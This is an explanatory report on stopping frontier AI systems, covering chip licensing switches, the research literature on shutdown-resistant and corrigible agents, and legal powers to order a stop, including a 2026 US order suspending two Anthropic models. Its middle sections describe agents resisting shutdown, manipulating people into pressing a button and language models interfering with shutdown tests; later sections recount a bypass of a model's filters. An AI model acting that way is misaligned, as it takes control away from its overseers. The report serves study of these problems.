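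The act could still make later controls easier if it leads manufacturers to put secure identities and signed replies into their chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the chips' location for US government audits, which supports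 Foster's account.

### Nvidia's case against built-in switches

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, accepts software that customers control but rejects permanent switches in hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), it argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It also pointed out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a remote shutdown could kill people.

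Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia published the statement in Chinese as well as English, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The security argument is still serious, because hackers can use a company's own remote management system to disable its equipment. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers got into the management network of the satellite internet company Viasat and used it to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Engineers in Germany lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines.

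A hostile state could abuse a licensing system by blocking new licences to shut down its enemy's chips. A developer or smuggler could also steal the private key, forge licences and ignore every order to stop. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government access to users' messages. The cryptographer Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could forge the data the government needed for that access and still encrypt their messages. This flaw is more like licence forgery than a hostile shutdown.

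Dividing the private key among several bodies would reduce both risks. Suppose five bodies each hold a share and any three can sign a licence. A thief would need to steal three shares, and if an attack disabled two bodies, the other three could still sign. But a deliberate stop would also require at least three bodies to refuse. If all five had to sign, any one could force a stop by refusing, but a fault at any one could also cause a stop.

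Nvidia's medical examples are a reason to limit a mechanism to large data-centre chips. Such a rule need not affect a scanner or a games console with its own processor, but it would still affect a hospital that uses a model running in a data centre, so the hospital would need its fallback. Nvidia's warning about secret backdoors is less relevant to an open licensing scheme, because buyers would know about the licence and experts could examine the design. A switch that covers only one developer's models is also a less attractive target than one that covers every chip, because an attacker who took control of it could do less damage.

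### Chips already sold

New hardware can't control chips people have already bought. Manufacturers could update the firmware on some of them, and owners could put others into sealed boxes with a supervisor. Honest owners might comply, but someone who wanted to avoid a stop could refuse the update or hide the chips.

Older chips without the mechanism would provide a smaller share of computing power as people bought new ones. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide at most one-eighth of the total after three years. That eighth would still equal all the computing power that existed when the rule began, enough to run the models of that time and probably better ones, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Stopping any model that already exists therefore depends on developers, cloud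 companies and data-centre operators who know where it is running and have practised switching it off.

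## Systems that accept being switched off

Engineers can stop a running AI system more easily if it does not interfere. Since about 2010, researchers have studied how to design systems that let people switch them off, mostly using mathematical models of simplified agents.

An agent that picks whichever action best achieves its goal will tend to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve most goals once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers in this field use "wants" and "prefers" as shorthand for how an agent behaves.

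The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind, is not hard to shut down because it doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't do anything about it if it did. The problem begins with agents that know they can be shut down and can influence whether that happens, for instance by copying themselves to another server. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that tried to cause the press might do harm to get people to shut it down. Competence matters because developers may prefer a useful agent to one that is merely easy to stop.

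In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) use the broader term "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with people's attempts to correct it, which includes making sure that any other agents it builds can also be shut down. They doubt that designers can achieve this by adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. An agent that still gains from blocking the switch has a reason to look for a way that the designers' definition of "blocking" doesn't cover.

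### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn the wrong behavior from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes. An agent that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

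Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Let *r* be the reward just received, *s*′ the next situation, *a*′ an action available there, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The targets are

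Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose *r* is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, but the operator interrupts and forces an action worth 2. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it lowers its value estimate for whatever led to the interruption and learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this in Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the agent updates its table using an action drawn from its own normal behaviour instead of the forced one.

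The proof that this works applies only in the long run, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions would prevent that, so the agent must sometimes carry on after somebody has pressed the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as it learns. This is acceptable in a simulation but could be dangerous with a physical robot.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent the right rewards, so their method keeps interruptions from distorting a good goal but does not correct a bad one. An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to prepare for a planned stop, such as one at 2 a.m. every day. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe, and mention policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods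 to train language models with reinforcement learning.

### Compensating an agent for being stopped

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to the switch. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI might take control of the detonator, or of the person holding it. It would have no reason to do so if it expected to do equally well whether or not it was destroyed.

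Soares and colleagues put this into equations. The agent receives a payoff *U*ₙ for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and *U*ₛ, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. If the shutdown payoff is too low, the agent will make an effort to stop people pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will try to make them press it. The designers therefore add a correction *f* to the shutdown payoff:

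*f* = E(*U*ₙ | button not pressed) − E(*U*ₛ | button pressed),

where E is the average that the agent expects. If it expects normal work to be worth 100 and shutting down to be worth 10, *f* is 90, and it expects 100 in both cases. It will then give up nothing to influence the button. Once somebody has pressed it, the agent shuts down, because the correction is fixed by then and only shutting down can raise its payoff.

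The first fault is that the agent has no reason to make what it builds obey the shutdown button. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines obey the button with only a slight loss to its normal work. It won't do so, however dangerous the machines might be after a shutdown, because the correction makes up for any loss it would then suffer, and so it behaves as though nobody will ever press the button.

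The second fault is that the agent can gain by arranging to be shut down when it is unlucky. Suppose it will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the payoff in the unpressed case is always 10, and the correction raises the payoff in the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press it.

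Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the second fault, but that the first would be harder to fix. They also noted that shutting down is difficult to define. If an agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

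*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends an agent whose aim is to be shut down. If the agent gained control of its off-button, it would press the button, so an escape from human control would end in a shutdown rather than in harm to people. The danger is that an agent without access to the button would manipulate people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. How serious it is depends on whether causing trouble is the easiest way for the agent to get itself switched off, and designers would have to rule that out for each new setting.

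### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept being stopped because it can learn something from the decision to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

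Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off-switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the human is rational and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

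Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This beats acting at once only if *e* is below 6/13, about 0.46. A robot that is more confident about the action tolerates fewer mistakes, as the table shows for the same payoffs.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is best if the human's error rate is below |
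|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

In the first row, acting would do harm on average, so the robot's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. In the last row, the robot is certain, so it gains nothing from waiting and will bypass any human who might be wrong.

Sometimes a machine should ignore its user. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off-switch. But a robot that wrongly thinks it understands the situation better than a competent adult would ignore the adult for the same reason.

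Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Like the original paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 generalisation of the model, points out that a robot too unsure of what people want leaves so many decisions to them that it is of little use. In a later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals a preference and the robot uses machine learning to estimate what the human values. If the human is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty. The human must also be right often enough, as the table shows.

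### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The game assumes that the robot's doubts are reasonable. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that programmers' errors can remove the robot's incentive to obey. An order to stop changes the robot's mind only if the robot was built to take seriously that the human might be right.

Suppose a robot is considering the same action and can ignore an order to stop from a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot starts with a 30 per cent chance that the action is harmful, the order raises that to 79 per cent. Continuing would be worth about −14, so the robot stops. If a programming mistake makes it start with a chance of 0.1 per cent, the order raises that to only 0.9 per cent. Continuing still looks worth about 9.7, so the robot treats the order as a human error and carries on. The robot is reasoning correctly from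 a wrong initial estimate, and the people who made the mistake can't use the switch to correct it. Carey therefore recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that the programmers have implemented one small, checked component correctly.

Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2015. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It might test opiates and stimulants on people to see which work better, and still resist if they tried to switch it off to make it stop.

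The human may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

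| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an assistant that shares the human's aims can be right to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

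If the human knew everything the assistant knew, the assistant could always wait without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, though not all of it, can make the best assistant wait less often, and so can more communication. Their model covers a single decision and assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier example, a perfect human's judgement adds 6 to the robot's expected payoff, so the robot would act at once if waiting for an answer reduced the payoff by more than 6.

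### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy fairly ordinary conditions. The first shows that an agent that prefers a shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that an agent able to distinguish outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Patience makes an agent useful for long projects, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent will also make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

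Any successful design must break at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Given two runs of ten steps, it prefers the one that achieves more, but it has no preference between a run of ten steps and one of a hundred. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would switch to the shorter run if somebody added a small reward to it. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so its designers don't need to keep the payoffs exactly balanced, which utility indifference requires.

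Suppose this agent collects coins and could spend one to make a shutdown less likely. Whether it is then shut down early or survives, it ends up with one coin fewer than it could have had in a run of that length, so it has no reason to spend the coin. The argument applies only when resisting shutdown requires the agent to give something up.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train such agents in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can press a button to postpone its shutdown. The training encourages the agent to vary the length of its runs, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agents learned to choose between lengths almost at random, and they collected nearly as many coins as they could at each length.

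Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. The usefulness measure in these experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. The loss is a real drawback when an agent ought to extend its own run, as a delivery robot might by recharging its battery, but it matters less if people decide how long the agent runs.

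*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises another objection. Because Thornley's agent considers each length separately, it gives full weight to the case in which it outlasts a shutdown order, however unlikely, and so might prepare for it. The paper instead proposes transforming an agent's goal so that accepting a correction earns the reward the agent would have expected if it could have refused without penalty. The paper claims that this meets four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, and offers an extension for the fifth, which concerns any agents the system creates.

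*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a second theoretical paper, proves that no single reward signal can satisfy all five requirements across a class of settings in which an agent can, among other things, switch itself off or rewrite its own rewards. It instead proposes several values in a strict order, with deference to people ranked above the agent's task. This avoids trading safety for performance, but designers still have to define deference correctly.

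### How likely resistance is

Researchers disagree about the size of the danger these designs address. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved results suggesting that, for most possible goals, the best plan avoids shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how a particular agent will behave, and that developers do not choose goals at random.

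Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a 2023 proof by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might still have an even chance of stealing an albino one. Real systems apply much more of what they have learned to new cases.

He also argues that Thornley's theorems leave out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but still drop it when its owner says so. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This reply depends on the agent having roughly the right values and beliefs, and Carey found that this condition could fail. Thorstad shows that nobody has proved that capable agents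 will resist a shutdown that would prevent a catastrophe, but a developer that promises to stop a system still needs some assurance that it won't resist.

### From idealised agents to language models

These results all concern idealised agents with known goals or preferences, mostly in small, fully specified worlds. Engineers can't add the correction *f* to a language model's goal, because no line of code states that goal, and they can't set the model's doubt about human wishes to 30 per cent. Developers use training to influence how a model responds to shutdown, but they can't be sure that what it learned will hold in new situations. Thorstad notes that in controlled studies some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Some proposed laws would make such interference a reason to order a stop.

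Thornley's approach is closer to current practice than utility indifference is, because it comes with a training method, and Cullen and colleagues have begun extending it to language models. But an agent's even choice between run lengths in a grid world is weak evidence of how an agent that writes software for days and can start other agents would behave. Until there is better evidence, developers can't rely on a model to accept being switched off and still need controls outside it.

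The case of the warehouse robot suggests that developers can check now whether training penalises a model for being interrupted. This happens if an operator cuts short a training task and the scoring system records a failure. Removing interrupted runs from the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can introduce a bias of its own. A developer would have to compare models trained with different scoring rules and test how each responds to being stopped in tasks unlike those it trained on.

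## Legal powers to order a stop

An off switch is of little use in an emergency unless someone has the authority to order its use, and few laws give anyone that authority. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these provide a way to stop an AI system that is already running, while the other four apply to a service or a particular use. None covers the servers, chips or power supply that keep a system running.

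### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help run critical infrastructure, manage workers, score borrowers or assist the police, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt them in a safe state.

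A business using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. Perez points out that the supplier writes those instructions and that the business has no independent way to discover the danger. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it doesn't let any public authority halt a system directly. If an AI system at a waterworks malfunctions, the operators can halt it, but a regulator has to use the slower procedures for dangerous products. National authorities can require a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and may give it up to fifteen working days to comply.

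Article 14 does not apply yet, so the Act does not currently oblige anyone to fit a stop button. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are in Articles 8 to 27 (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

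### Taking a general-purpose model off the market

The European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have extra time to comply for models they released before the duties began.

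For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. A model that earned €10 billion a year would earn that much in about 55 days. The fine could therefore outweigh the gain from defying a short order, but perhaps not a long one. It is still a much stronger deterrent than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

Article 93 covers whether a model is available on the European market, so a developer could obey an order under it and still run the model elsewhere or in its own laboratory. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face in July was never meant for release, so there would have been nothing to withdraw or recall.

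OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they are complying with the Act. Developers that follow its safety chapter promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its most serious risks are unacceptable. As with the companies' own safety frameworks, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable.

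### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

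These requests don't mean that a company has broken the law (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told a journalist who had asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have ordered any of these measures yet.

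Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban also covers a general-purpose image tool if users can easily produce such images with it and the developer has not taken adequate precautions.

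### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the problem or if the circumstances are serious. Under newer rules on AI that imitates human companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, a company that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Perez argues that China designed these powers to control information. The powers apply to services, so a company might have to close its chatbot but could go on running the model behind it.

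South Korea has a broader emergency power. The head of any central government agency can require a company to carry out an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or physical injury, unless the company has good cause to refuse. The company does not decide whether the danger is great enough. But Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body is responsible for it. In Vietnam, a law in force since March 2026 lets state agencies require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

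### What American law allows

Congress has not given any federal agency the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials who want to stop a model must therefore rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

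Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. These controls limit who may receive something, but they don't give the government a general power to stop a company from serving American customers, pause its training or shut down agents on its own servers.

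A president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the act would be an even weaker basis for restricting a model than export controls, because it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the major questions doctrine was central to that decision. Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance, which could include shutting down a leading AI model.

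The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete a face-recognition model trained on customers' pictures without proper consent, along with the data taken from those pictures. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from its facial-recognition images and stop using the technology in its shops for five years. In both cases the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything, since outsiders can't easily check whether a copy remains. The agency acts against unlawful business conduct, so its powers may not cover a dangerous model whose developer hasn't broken consumer law.

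State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require them to report serious safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Neither law lets the authority interrupt the model. An Illinois law of August 2025 bans companies from offering therapy by AI but doesn't give the state control over the underlying model.

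According to Perez, the nearest thing to a stop in American AI law is a California labelling rule. It requires a developer to revoke a business's licence to an AI system within 96 hours of discovering that the business has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the operator to end a conversation, even with a user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

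| Power | Who can order the stop | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The human overseer | A running high-risk system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 93 | European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | Since August 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Regulators | A service | Since August 2023 |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | Head of any central agency | A running system | Since 2020 |
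| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access, if access is an export | Used in June 2026 |
| US consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission | Models built through unlawful conduct | Used in 2021 and 2024 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | Incident reports only | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |

### The order of 12 June 2026

The only known case of a government taking a frontier model offline began with an American export control order. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested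 Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary, and the government acted about a day later. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "until further notice" it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

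Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available, so customers had a weaker substitute.

The letter, as quoted by Reuters, described an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence that somebody could get round the filters.

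David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order as a last resort. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the bypass was serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack demonstration Amazon had described.

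If Anthropic is right, the order prevented little harm, because attackers could have used another model. But the government had a reason for concern even if the flaws were minor. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model behind a set of filters, and the discovery of one way around the filters suggested there might be others. Anthropic itself had said that people would probably find more serious ones eventually.

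### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department often uses them to block sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. It had never before used one to cut off all foreigners from a product previously free of export controls.

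*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the legal authority as plausible. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. The model's weights would fit the definition more easily, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. Controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers it might need to fix the problem. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that the filters were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

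He also notes a weakness in the government's case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful that letting a foreigner in the United States use a model counts as an export. It counts only if it releases the technology itself, and a user never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that rivals copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the rules still don't treat sharing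 the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The rule cited in the letter was also much narrower than the order. The rule concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, but the order cut off access for nearly every foreigner in the world. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence and whether the department had followed the required consultation procedure.

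On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies (Quartz, 2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" on the risks (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

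The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and that blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about ways to bypass its safeguards.

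The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying.

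Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order. They may still have considered the specific bypass serious, but the public cannot tell, because this summary of their view comes from the company they were testing.

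### What a government can do in hours

The June order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours and before anyone has proved harm. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and had a lot to lose by obeying, but it complied the same evening. The criminal penalties for defying the order gave it a strong reason to obey. By contrast, no developer is known to have voluntarily withdrawn a model from the public in 2026.

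But the order stopped the models for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. An export order would also work poorly against agents that attacked other organisations from an American data centre, since the attack could continue without any export.

The government had not published what would trigger an order, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand. The letter also did not say what the company had to do to end the order. On 18 June the four members of Congress were still asking which criteria would apply and who would decide. In hindsight, the main condition for ending it seems to have been a classifier that blocked one technique, but another developer can't assume that the same would be enough.

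Without published criteria, it is also hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said this type of letter did not require such a review (S&P Global (2026)).

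The government also had few options between doing nothing and cutting off all foreigners. Rasser suggests that a narrow bypass might call for a repair and closer monitoring, with an emergency order only for an acute threat. The 18-day loss of access was expensive for businesses that had built products on the models, and Legion told the court that the loss was threatening the company's survival. A pause of a few days to test Amazon's claim would have been easier to justify, because most of the harm came from how long the order lasted and how many people it affected.

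Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Having just lost its best product, Anthropic had an obvious interest in asking for a fairer process, but Amodei had made a similar proposal earlier that month, before the order arrived. His proposal included protections against political favouritism.

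The order may also affect companies that never receive one. Kessler told Congress that developers who don't follow the voluntary arrangement for new models now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit them. That month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although its agreement with the government was voluntary. Officials can therefore get a developer to hold back a model without issuing an order, which leaves courts less to review.

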